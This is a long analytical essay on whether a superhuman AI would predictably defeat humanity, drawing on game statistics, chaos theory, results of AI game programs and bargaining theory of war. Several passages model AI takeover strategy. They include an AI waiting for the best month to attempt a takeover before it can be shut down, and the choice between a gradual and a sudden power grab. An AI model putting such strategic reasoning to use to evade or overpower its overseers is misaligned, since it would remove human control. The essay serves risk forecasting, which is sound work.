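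Over 21 games Ann wins 15.5 on average, five more than half. Luck typically moves that total up or down by about two games (the standard deviation, √(21 × 0.74 × 0.26)), so she loses the match only if she does about two and a half standard deviations worse than average. Her average lead grows in proportion to the number of games, but the effect of luck grows only with the square root. A player with a small edge is therefore a predictable winner only if the match is very long.

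| Chance in each game | Best of 5 | Best of 21 | Best of 101 | Games needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 68% | 84% | about 540 |
| 60% | 68% | 83% | 98% | about 130 |
| 74% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% | 21 |

Some of the luck in chess averages out over the moves of a single game. Programs win less reliably at Stratego and Generals.io, where players can't see everything, so a forecaster would want a longer match in those games.

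### What breaks the arithmetic

The calculation assumes that the games are independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Bob knows a trick like the one that beats KataGo. If he knows it, Ann wins 10% of their games, and if he doesn't, she wins 90%. Her chance of winning any one game is still 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. But her chance of winning a best-of-21 match is now only about 80%, and a longer match can't raise it above 80%, because playing more games doesn't change whether Bob knows the trick.

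Real encounters often share a cause in this way. If a thousand companies run the same software, an AI's attacks on them are closer to one trial than to a thousand independent ones. The same is true if people find a weakness shared by a thousand copies of one AI.

Early luck can also snowball. If each win brings money, territory or computers that make the next win easier, a small lead may settle everything. Ann's chance of getting k games ahead of Bob before he gets k ahead of her is

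1/(1 + (0.26/0.74)^k)

If a lead of one game decides the contest, the stronger player wins 74% of the time. This rises to 89% if a lead of two is needed and 99.5% if a lead of five is needed. Scheduling a hundred more games would not change these chances, because the contest would be over before they were played.

A defeat may also have different consequences for the two sides. Suppose an AI has a 74% chance of winning each of ten independent encounters. If people would shut it down after any defeat, it has to win all ten, and its chance of doing so is 0.74^10, or about 5%. If any victory by the same AI would instead be final, humanity has to win all ten, and its chance is about one in 700,000.

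### A long series or a single attempt

Some people picture the conflict as many small encounters in hacking, business, research and persuasion that humanity would lose on average. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argued that an AI only has to outperform humans, not overcome the limits of physics. In the commenter's example, a top pinball player who never got tired, kept perfect time and could play in several places at once would win every competition. The argument works best for a gradual takeover in which no single loss would matter much, and less well if a few encounters matter far more than the rest. For example, an AI that had won thousands of business deals could still lose the contest if a government managed to shut down its servers.

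Others, most famously Yudkowsky, think there will be one critical attempt at aligning a superhuman AI. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten wrote that people who fail to align their AI the first time probably won't get a second chance. This is mainly a claim about what humans can learn. Engineers usually improve a design by watching it fail, but here the first serious failure would leave nobody able to correct it.

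The claim makes the danger worse but the winner harder to forecast, because luck doesn't average out in a single attempt and a 74% chance stays at 74%. Believers in a predictable AI victory can answer that a single takeover would contain thousands of steps, much as a chess game contains dozens of moves. But having many steps makes an AI victory more predictable only if the AI can recover from a failed one. A chess player can usually play on after a small error, whereas an AI whose plan needs every step to succeed is like a contestant who must win all ten encounters.

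### Waiting for good odds

The AI might also be able to choose when the single attempt happens. In a simple model, its chance of winning if it acts changes every month and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If somebody else picks the month, its chance is 50% on average.

If the AI can see each month's odds and has ten months to act, it is much more likely to win. In the last month it must accept whatever odds it gets, which average 50%. In the month before, it should act only if the odds are above 50%. That happens half the time, and the odds then average 75%. Otherwise it should wait for the last month. Its chance of winning with two months left is therefore 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 50% = 62.5%. Repeating this calculation for each earlier month gives 86% with ten months left.

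Waiting helps the AI less if people might switch it off or replace it in the meantime. With a 10% risk of that each month, its chance of winning levels off at about 70%, however long it is prepared to wait. The AI also has to judge the odds correctly. If its estimates are noisy, the month that looks best will often be one whose odds it has overestimated.

### Chaos and long plans

Judging the odds requires prediction, and chaotic systems limit how far ahead anyone can predict. In such systems, tiny differences at the start grow until they swamp any forecast. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) shows that the uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's round disks. After 12 bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, so one that began the size of an atom is as large as a disk. Measuring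 the starting position a million times more precisely extends the forecast by fewer than nine bounces. A companion piece, AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, concludes that chaos puts provable ceilings on some abilities, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

Computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply a similar idea to a conflict with AI in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They accept that there may be AI systems far better than people in many fields, but they distinguish work that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from strategies whose value becomes clear only after years.

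At short range, a sophisticated model forecasts much better than a simple rule of thumb, such as expecting average weather for the season. Its errors grow with time, and beyond some horizon it can do no better than the rule. Barak and Edelman think the same is true of economic forecasts and of long-term strategy, which depends on many people who are hard to predict. If so, an AI would have a large advantage over humans as an engineer but a much smaller one as a chief executive.

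Five-day weather forecasts are now as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, according to the American Economic Association's research summary *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021). Forty years of better models and computers extended the range of forecasts with that accuracy by only about four days.

Barak and Edelman's evidence about leaders is weaker. On the Swedish army's tests of recruits, men who later ran firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Members of parliament averaged 0.7 and doctors 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, around three standard deviations above the mean.

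A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, pointed out that executives also need luck, charisma and emotional intelligence. Few people are exceptional at everything, so executives' average intelligence would be moderate even if more intelligence always helped. Edelman agreed that the argument about executives might be the essay's weakest. The Swedish scores also cover only the human range.

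Barak and Edelman argue that people in a conflict would have their own AI systems for short-term work such as finding security holes. If extra intelligence stops helping with long-range planning, an AI that plans for itself would lack a decisive advantage over people with such tools. A footnote in their essay gives a less encouraging precedent from chess. Teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines, but major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped, presumably because the human no longer added anything. Barak and Edelman expect running a company or a country to be different, but whether it is depends on the disputed claim about planning.

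Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, thought they had misapplied chaos theory. She argued that forecasts eventually become no better than noise in systems that settle into a stable pattern, but that wealth and technology have long kept growing and could grow much further. In her view, an AI could plan to accumulate them without foreseeing the details. Barak replied that simple rules best capture the predictable part of such trends, and that the rest is noise, to which complicated strategies are especially sensitive. A reader of his blog objected that the AI needs to find only one elaborate plan that works. But it would also have to recognise that plan in advance, and noise makes this difficult.

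Events since 2022 test only part of the argument. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) puts the time horizon of AI agents on some software tasks above a hundred hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable. It also questions whether "time horizon" means much for projects of several weeks, since several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging but can more easily divide a larger project. If long projects are mostly strings of short tasks, an AI could carry out a long one without exceptional foresight. But this evidence comes from software projects, which give quick feedback and have no opponent trying to make them fail.

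### Wars, elections and cultures

Lee makes a broader argument in Understanding AI. He thinks wars, elections and cultural change are too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict fully, and hence to control. He draws support from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* itself, where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI resembles evolution. They say that if evolution ran again in similar circumstances, it would produce something very different from the peacock's tail, and nobody could predict the specifics.

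Lee accepts this, but thinks it should limit AI systems as well. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to work out the secrets of DNA and design new forms of life. Lee answers that organisms are also products of evolution, and that finding out how they respond to a change takes slow experiments that often go wrong. He expects the same of societies, though he allows that AI could help win battles or influence elections.

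His argument is persuasive against an AI that foresees everything, but to win a contest an AI would only have to cope with complexity better than humans do. A LessWrong writer makes a related objection in *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, arguing that if chaos ruled out effective planning, it would rule it out for humans too. An AI's advantage would then depend on how much useful regularity people have failed to notice, and the writer sees no reason to assume there is little left. There is no way to measure how much remains, so this reply weakens the claim that AI couldn't win but doesn't support a 99% forecast that it would.

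### Reacting instead of predicting

Heninger acknowledges that some people are very good at pinball. They catch the ball on the flippers, aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, and avoid the parts of the table where its path becomes chaotic. The essayist Gwern replied on LessWrong that this defeats Heninger's argument, because experts can keep a ball in play for days without needing to predict the twelfth bounce, and stop mainly from exhaustion.

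Gwern argues that, in general, speed, good predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. Fusion researchers use magnets to confine plasma, a very hot gas. The plasma is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but a fast control system corrects small disturbances before they grow. The controller can be quite simple. A pendulum will even balance upside down if a motor vibrates its pivot fast enough.

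Economists have studied the same trade-off. *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) models a decision-maker who receives new forecasts over time and can revise earlier choices at a cost. When revising costs little, accurate short-run forecasts are worth much more than long-run ones, and this can hold even when revising costs a lot. A farmer choosing a crop, however, can't replant in midsummer, so he needs a good forecast for the whole season.

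This answers much of Barak and Edelman's argument. An AI that thinks faster than people could adjust its plans every hour, so it wouldn't need a strategy that stayed correct for ten years. But it would still need some way to correct events. The pinball player has flippers and the fusion researchers have magnets, while an AI that controls no factories or servers has little. Unlike plasma, people also change their behaviour once they notice that somebody is steering them.

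Lee's examples differ in how quickly actions show results. A commander can respond to a battle within minutes. A campaign can adjust to the polls every day until the vote. It may take a generation to learn whether a cultural intervention worked, however fast an AI thinks.

Reacting quickly therefore helps an AI most if it gains power gradually, through many steps it can reverse. In a sudden attack, the AI has to commit itself before it learns whether its forecast was right. If chaos cut its chance of winning each encounter to 60%, it would still have a 99% chance of winning a majority of about 130 independent encounters, but a single attack would have only a 60% chance of success.

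## AI in games with hidden information, real-time play and several players

In chess, two players take turns and both see every piece. Critics of the chess comparison point out that a conflict between humanity and an AI would have hidden information and no turns, and might involve more than two parties. Researchers have built programs for games with one or more of these features, and several now beat the best human players. But these programs lose individual games far more often than the chess engine Stockfish does, and most of them learned from a fast simulator, which nobody has for a real conflict.

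### Why hidden information is hard

Poker is a game of imperfect information because the players can't see each other's cards. A chess player can look for the best move in the current position, but a poker player's best move also depends on what she would have done with different cards.

Suppose there is $100 in the pot and Ann bets another $100 on the last round. Bob has to pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so he should call if more than a third of her bets are bluffs. If she never bluffs, he can fold every time she bets, and her strong hands win only the $100 already in the pot. If exactly a third of her bets are bluffs, he does equally well by calling or folding, so he cannot exploit her bluffing. How she should play her weak hands therefore depends on how she plays her strong ones. She also has to choose her bluffs unpredictably, or he will learn to recognise them.

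Balanced strategies of this kind make up a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average against any opponent, provided the players take turns in each seat. An equilibrium player can still lose any single hand. Most of the programs described below are designed to approximate such a strategy.

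The difficulty grows with how much each side can hide. A Texas hold'em player holds one of 1,326 possible pairs of cards, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026). In the board game Stratego, a player's pieces have more than 10^33 possible arrangements.

### From poker to Diplomacy

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player poker against four top professionals in January 2017. It won by almost 15 big blinds per hundred hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's usual win rate at around 5. Each night, Libratus worked out better responses to the bet sizes the professionals had used against it, so a weakness they found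 one day might be gone the next.

Pluribus, the successor to Libratus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee breaking even, so the evidence of Pluribus's strength is its winning record over 10,000 hands. The professionals were not allowed to team up against it.

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight in real time and see only part of the map. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019, in a version of the game restricted to 17 of its more than 100 characters. OpenAI then let the public play it online for a few days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, but 29 teams beat it, some more than once. Players could confuse and beat an earlier OpenAI program, which played one against one, by luring a crowd of computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map.

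DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II, another real-time game, first from recordings of human games and then by playing in a league of programs, some of which trained only to find the others' weaknesses. By late 2019 it was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. The professional MaNa had lost five games to an earlier version in December 2018, but a month later he won a rematch against a version with a more human-like view of the map. He repeatedly raided the program's base with a few units, and its army kept turning back to deal with them.

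In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. DeepMind's DeepNash learned the game by self-play alone and chose its moves without looking ahead. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place there.

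Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, think this result makes DeepNash look stronger than it is. Most strong players had left the site by 2022, and those who remained didn't know that they were facing a program, or that the same trick could work on it twice. At the 2023 world championship, where people knew what they were playing, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met. Its win rate fell from 84% to 68% against these stronger and better-informed opponents.

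Diplomacy has seven players, who negotiate in private and then all move at once. Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, played 40 anonymous online games in 2022. It scored more than double the human average and placed in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. This is the most relevant of the older results to a conflict with many parties, because no player can win at Diplomacy by calculation alone. Cicero played as well as good humans, but the result doesn't show that it could reliably beat them.

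### How Ataraxos plays Stratego

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, is the first to beat the best human at Stratego. It works in four steps:

1. **Self-play.** One neural network arranges the pieces and another moves them. They start out playing at random, play against themselves, and become more likely to repeat decisions that led to wins. Nobody shows them any human games.
2. **Damping.** In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to whatever beats its current strategy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. To prevent such cycles, the training penalises the networks for straying too far from random play, and it limits how much each update can change them. Early on, the penalty is strong and the updates are large. Both shrink as the networks improve.
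3. **A model of hidden pieces.** In self-play, the computer knows what every piece really is. A third network, the belief network, studies these games and learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see.
4. **Search.** Before each move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate many plausible versions of the hidden pieces. It tries its candidate moves in each version, plays each line out for up to 40 moves and estimates who is winning. It then averages the estimates, makes one more small learning update that applies only to this decision, and picks its move at random from the resulting probabilities.

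If an unknown piece is a bomb in three of ten sampled versions, attacking it may look good in seven and disastrous in three. The average determines how likely Ataraxos is to attack. The search took about 1.3 seconds per move on one graphics chip.

Search added about 120 points to the move network's rating. When the researchers replaced the belief network with guesses made by assuming the opponent moved at random, search added only about 50.

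Training used 163 million games and cost less than $8,000. It took about a week on 16 graphics chips and a few more days on four. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million to train. A few academics could therefore succeed in 2025 at a task that a large company had failed at three years earlier.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent over 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Niemeijer earned a fixed fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could study its habits between games. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1, a score of 85% with draws counted as half. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played it 40 times and won twice.

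Top players found that Ataraxos bluffed in ways they considered too risky and put its flag in corners that people find hard to defend. They described it as "preternaturally lucky", always seeming to have the right piece in the right place. Its skill looked like luck to its opponents because nobody could see what information it had or how it had assessed the risks. This fits the idea that we can expect a stronger opponent to win even if we don't understand its moves.

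The researchers used the same method for Barrage Stratego, a shorter variant with eight pieces a side. Without search, Ataraxos beat the fourth-ranked player 29 to 17 and the third-ranked 36 to 12. It beat Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, only 26 to 21, a margin that could easily be due to chance. With search, it beat him 31 to 14, with 5 draws, although he already knew its style from the earlier series.

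### Chess in the fog

Fog of War chess follows almost the same rules as chess, but each player sees only the squares her own pieces can move to, and wins by capturing the enemy king. Nobody announces a check, so a player can lose her king to a piece she never saw.

Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe Obscuro, a program that keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million. For each move, it samples at most a few hundred of these positions and builds a tree of possible continuations. It then computes a strategy close to an equilibrium for that tree, extends the tree where the strategy leads, and repeats both steps until time runs out. When it randomises, it chooses among at most three moves.

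Poker programs could consider everything that both players might think about each other's cards, because that came to about 1.6 million combinations. In Fog of War chess, the equivalent number can reach 10^18, so Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, considers only some of the possibilities. It takes into account what the opponent might believe, but drops a position once it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out. This shortcut has no mathematical guarantee, but it works well in practice.

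Obscuro won a 20-game match 16–4 in August 2024 against the top-ranked player on Chess.com. Each side had three minutes a game plus two seconds a move, and the human had a night between the two days of play to look for weaknesses. Because the match had only 20 games, Obscuro's true chance of beating this player in a game could be between about 56% and 94%. Obscuro also won 97 of 100 other games against people of varying strength.

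More thinking time makes Obscuro stronger, but by less and less. With an eighth of a second per move, it scored 56.4% against a copy with half that time, a gain of about 45 rating points. With 16 seconds, it scored 52.3% against a copy with 8, a gain of about 16 points.

### Half a second a turn

Generals.io is an online war game played in half-second turns, with both players moving at once. Each player starts with a base called a general and wins by capturing the enemy's. Captured land produces more soldiers, so small early gains can decide the game. A player sees only her own squares and those next to them, plus a scoreboard of how much land and how many soldiers each player has.

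Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent by having it play against its current self and rewarding it only for the result of each game. At first it almost never found the enemy general, so it had little to learn from. The researchers therefore started the two generals a few steps apart and increased the distance as the agent improved. Training took seven days on four graphics chips.

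The agent played on the public site for two months and came first in all ten weekly rankings. It won 946 of its 1,147 games, or 82.5%. It won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the game's players regard as the best ever. It won 32 and lost 18 against shimatetsu, who shared the highest human rating in that period. Fifty games is a small sample, and the statistical lower bound on its win rate against shimatetsu is only 51%.

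The site's ratings also depend on how quickly they respond to new results. When Straka and colleagues recalculated them from all 173,776 ranked games of the period, the agent came first under all six methods they tried, but the most reactive method still left a 25% chance that some other player was at least as strong.

### Superhuman programs that often lose

In these games, an AI can be called "superhuman" and still lose a quarter of the time, though the word has suggested an unbeatable opponent since chess engines became far stronger than people.

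| Game | Program and opponent | Won–lost–drawn | Games lost | Rating lead implied by the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Ataraxos v. Niemeijer | 15–1–4 | 5% | about 300 |
| Fog of War chess | Obscuro v. top-ranked player | 16–4–0 | 20% | about 240 |
| Generals.io | Straka and colleagues' agent v. Mithraaaa | 189–67 | 26% | about 180 |
| Barrage Stratego | Ataraxos v. Niemeijer | 31–14–5 | 28% | about 120 |
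| Generals.io | Straka and colleagues' agent v. shimatetsu | 32–18 | 36% | about 100 |

None of the programs in the table has a lead close to Stockfish's 818 points over Magnus Carlsen.

One possible reason these AIs still lose some games is that they are only slightly better than the best humans, as Deep Blue was in 1997. If so, further training might widen the gap and raise their win rate. The other reason is luck, which training can't remove. A player may guess correctly where the flag is, or come across an undefended general while moving an army through the fog. Strong play also involves random choices, some of which turn out badly. Sokota and colleagues warn that randomising can make rating gaps in Stratego look smaller than they are.

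The agent's losses to weaker players suggest that luck matters a good deal in Generals.io. The agent lost 40 of 346 games, or about 12%, against people rated below 80 points on the site. Some of them may have been better than their ratings, since the site holds a player's rating down until she has played many games. Even so, a chess engine with a comparable lead over its opponents would hardly ever lose.

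Zhang and Sandholm point out that even a perfect player of Fog of War chess would sometimes lose to an opponent who moved at random. This must be very rare, because Obscuro won 1,000 games in a row against such an opponent. Its losses to the best human were probably due more to his skill, or to its own mistakes, than to such luck.

If a conflict with a superhuman AI were like Generals.io, a forecaster should give the AI perhaps a 65–75% chance of winning a single encounter with the best humans. Over a long series of independent encounters, the AI would be nearly certain to win the majority (see the previous section). A 99% forecast for a single encounter would need evidence that luck matters little in that kind of conflict, and the capability gap isn't such evidence.

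Defenders of the comparison can fairly object that these games hold the AI back. The Generals.io agent could move only once every half-second, like its opponents, and Obscuro had no more time on its clock than its human opponent. DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act. Ataraxos moved faster than people, but it had to wait for its opponent's reply. Without such limits, a program that wins 74% of its games might do much better.

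### What a simulator provides

All these programs played games with fixed rules and a result that a computer could score. Nearly all of them also practised in simulators that ran the game much faster than real time.

Ataraxos played 163 million practice games, which would have taken about 9,300 years if played one after another at half an hour each. Sokota and colleagues wrote their own simulator, which handles millions of moves a second. The simulator for Generals.io reaches almost 43 million turns a second on a single graphics chip. When Straka and colleagues fed it the moves from 10,000 real games, it reproduced every square of every turn.

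Obscuro is a partial exception, because it didn't train by self-play. It still relied on exact rules to generate future positions and on Stockfish to judge them. A version that used a crude scoring formula instead of Stockfish scored only 18% against the original. Zhang and Sandholm accept that their approach would not work directly in more complex games. Few games resemble one that already has a superhuman engine, and the list of possible positions might not fit in memory.

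Ataraxos shows how planning with an inaccurate model can make a program play worse. Its search predicts play by having its own network move for both sides, so the predictions are wrong to the extent that a human plays differently. A penalty normally keeps the search from departing too far from the network's own choices. When the researchers removed that penalty, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, well below its rating of 2095 with no search at all. By the Elo formula, the version with unrestrained search would score only about 11% against the version without search. The unrestrained search had found plans that worked against the opponent it modeled but failed against others.

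Nobody has an exact simulator of a conflict between humanity and an AI. An AI could rehearse some parts of it, such as breaking into a copy of a bank's software, but it couldn't make such a copy of a cabinet, a stock market or an army. It could train on imitations of people, as Leela did at chess, but the chess imitations came from an enormous record of games played under one set of rules. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

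An AI might still be able to win without a simulator. Human generals and politicians manage without millions of practice runs, and a sufficiently general AI might learn as they do, from books, observation and a few attempts. Programs like Ataraxos provide little evidence for or against this. Language models are a better test, because they learn mainly from text and can play many games without special training.

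### Language models at the poker table

Provost and colleagues had 14 language models play 5,000 hands each of two-player poker against GTO Wizard AI, a specialist program that plays close to an equilibrium. They used a statistical correction to remove most of the effect of luck in the cards. Every model lost. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands. GPT-4, the oldest, lost 136, more than the roughly 65 it would have lost by folding every hand.

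The researchers work for the company that makes GTO Wizard and sells tools for studying poker. They think the models are approaching the level of human professionals, but no humans took part. Their test counts only moves that lose money against a near-perfect opponent, so it doesn't measure predictability, which a clever human could exploit. GPT-5.3, for example, made a large early raise only with its best cards, so an observant opponent would know what it held.

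Some of the losses came from elementary errors. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by getting wrong whether the two were of the same suit. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) repeats an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but described a different hand, a king and a queen, and called it worthless.

They argue that the models have learned the theory but apply the wrong part of it. A model can explain when to bluff and still bluff at the wrong moment. To fix this, they wrote a library of expert advice covering about 60 betting situations, and a program that shows the model only the advice relevant to its current hand. The library cut GPT-5.5's losses to GTO Wizard AI from 13.2 big blinds per hundred hands to 5.7. Slumbot, a champion poker program from 2018, lost 19.4 to the same opponent. That doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 would beat Slumbot, since the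 two haven't played each other and a program that does better against a shared opponent can still lose the direct match.

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), a program that computes equilibrium strategies beat every language model tested in two simpler forms of poker, although GPT-4o won chips from two of three weaker learning programs. Language models did better in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025), where they came close to strong game programs but took longer over each move.

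A general model could also write a specialist program instead of playing the game itself. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues) had leading models write poker programs, which then played one another in six-player games. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs did best. The test compares models only with one another, but it shows how a system that is mediocre at a game might still produce a program that plays it very well. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, so an AI able to repeat that research would not need much money. But it would need a simulator, which it could write for Stratego but not for a war.

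### Bargaining, lying and playing against many

Adding players changes what it means to be stronger. Suppose three people divide $300 by majority vote. Any two can agree to take $150 each and leave the third with nothing, however clever she is. To get a share, she has to persuade one of the others to choose her as a partner, and her success depends partly on what they think of her.

There is little evidence on how well AI systems do this. Straka and colleagues' simulator can run team games and free-for-alls, but they trained their agent only for one-on-one play. Ataraxos beat the best earlier programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players cooperate against a third, and set new records at Hanabi, in which everyone works together. In both games, the researchers compared it with other programs, not with people, and neither game lets players talk freely.

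Most tests of language models in many-player games also lack human opponents, so a high rank in them is weak evidence of how a model would do against professionals. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, and GPT-5.2 came first, only slightly ahead of much cheaper models. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won a five-day contest between nine chatbots by playing the most consistently, while most of the models had trouble with bluffing and basic arithmetic.

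Werewolf is closer to a test of deception. A few players are secretly werewolves, the rest are villagers, and everyone argues about whom to vote out. Game Arena, a public platform that Google DeepMind launched with the data-science site Kaggle, added the game in February 2026. It ranks models by having each play all the others many times (Google, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*). Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places. They could spot a player whose votes contradicted its statements and use this to persuade their teammates. But the rankings don't show whether fooling another language model is easier or harder than fooling a person.

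*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested language models in the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. Each model played France 20 times against the same set of opposing models, which made results easier to compare. Larger models generally scored higher. Error rates were between 6% and 14%, which is to be expected, according to the study, from chatbots not trained for Diplomacy. Cicero was trained for the game and had a separate planner, which may be why its results against people are still the stronger evidence.

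*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares the tactics of human players and language models and examines which are associated with success in the game. It also cites earlier work in which models became better negotiators by practicing against copies of themselves with feedback, and in which changing the prompt alone made a cooperative model adversarial. Language models might therefore improve at bargaining by a method similar to self-play, though a computer can't score a negotiation as easily as a game of Stratego.

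In a typical game in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, o3 built up a large military and still stayed on good terms with the other players, even though players usually have reason to turn on whoever is winning. The players were all language models. Whether governments would stay as friendly towards an AI that was visibly gaining power depends on how real coalitions form, which a later section discusses.

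## What would count as winning

Every game in the previous section had a result that a computer could score. In chess, checkmate ends the game and neither player can dispute it. If nobody is making progress, the fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw. A conflict between humanity and an AI would have no such rules, and people haven't agreed on what would end it. Anyone who gives the AI a 99% chance of winning therefore has to say what they mean by winning.

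### Four questions in place of one

"Who won?" could mean at least four things:

- Does the AI reach its goals?
- Do humans survive?
- Do humans keep control, so that they still decide how the world is run?
- Does one side defeat the other, leaving it unable to fight back?

In the usual takeover story, the AI defeats humanity, kills everyone and gets what it wanted, so it wins under all four answers. In other outcomes, the winner depends on which answer we use.

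| Outcome | AI reaches its goals? | Humans survive? | Humans keep control? | One side defeats the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover that kills everyone | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Takeover that spares people | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Successful shutdown | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bargain | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Stalemate | Partly | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Mutual ruin | No | Perhaps some | Hardly | No |
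| AI that leaves humans alone | Yes | Yes | Yes, except over the AI | No |
| Slow loss of influence | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No |

An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would have defeated us, but it might still keep people alive and comfortable. An AI that only wanted to work on mathematics might copy itself to a few rented servers and leave people alone. A stalemate could last for decades if governments couldn't find every copy of an AI and the AI couldn't get enough computers to grow.

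Humanity and the AI could both lose, which can't happen in a zero-sum game such as chess. If a nuclear war destroyed the power grid, for example, both could end up with almost nothing. A 10% chance that humanity wins therefore doesn't imply a 90% chance that the AI does.

A forecaster could report several different probabilities that "AI wins", depending on what she counts as winning. Suppose she expects a takeover with probability 30%, a slow loss of human influence with 30%, a lasting bargain with 20% and a successful shutdown with 20%. She then gives the AI a 30% chance of defeating humanity, but a 60% chance that humans lose control, through either a takeover or a slow loss of influence. The chance that the AI gets at least part of what it wanted, through a takeover or a bargain, is 50%. If a third of takeovers killed everyone and nothing else did, the chance of extinction would be 10%.

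### Why a predictable winner might not have to fight

Chess players meet to play, but states can usually choose not to fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why they ever go to war. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree on a settlement beforehand.

In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole sum. The war is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gave each side more than $30. In general, if side A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides cA and cB as shares of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB.

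Now suppose the AI is 99% certain to win and the costs stay the same. War would be worth $79 to the AI and −$19 to humanity, so both sides would still prefer a deal that gave the AI $85 and humanity $15. Being the predictable winner gets the AI better terms but doesn't give it a reason to fight.

How much humanity could keep depends on what war would cost the AI. In this example, humanity could hold out for at most $21, or $2 if war cost the AI only $1. Fearon's cost terms also reflect how much each side would gain by winning, so an AI with little use for anything humans own would have a high cost term even if war did it little damage.

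Fearon gives two main reasons why rational sides might fail to reach a deal. The first is that each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. If both are sure they would win, both value war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. An AI that had found a hole in human defences couldn't prove it without revealing the hole, which people would then close, and an AI that had found nothing could make the same threat. Human negotiators would have to believe that the AI would win even though they didn't know how, which is the conclusion people draw from the chess comparison. If everyone believed it, this cause of war would disappear.

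The second reason is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Suppose the two sides divide $100 this year and another $100 next year. A war in either year costs each side $20, and the winner takes all the money from then on. Humanity would win a war this year 80% of the time, but the AI is improving and would win one next year 90% of the time. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × $200 − $20 = $140 to humanity. If humanity waits, it can get at most $100 this year and $30 next year, because by then the AI could get $70 by fighting. That totals $130, so humanity does better to attack now. A deal that gave humanity $100 this year and $50 next year would leave both sides better off than war, but nobody could make the AI pay the $50. Powell (2006) likewise concludes that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down and lead to war. This problem remains even if both sides agree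 on the odds.

Fearon is less convinced by a third reason, that some prizes can't be divided. Rivals can usually add side payments or take turns, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

He also assumes that neither side likes gambling, which is plausible for most leaders but may not hold for an AI. Suppose the odds are even again, and the AI's project needs at least $75 of the $100 to work. Humanity would concede at most $70, so no deal is useful to the AI and it might as well fight.

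### When peace is an equilibrium

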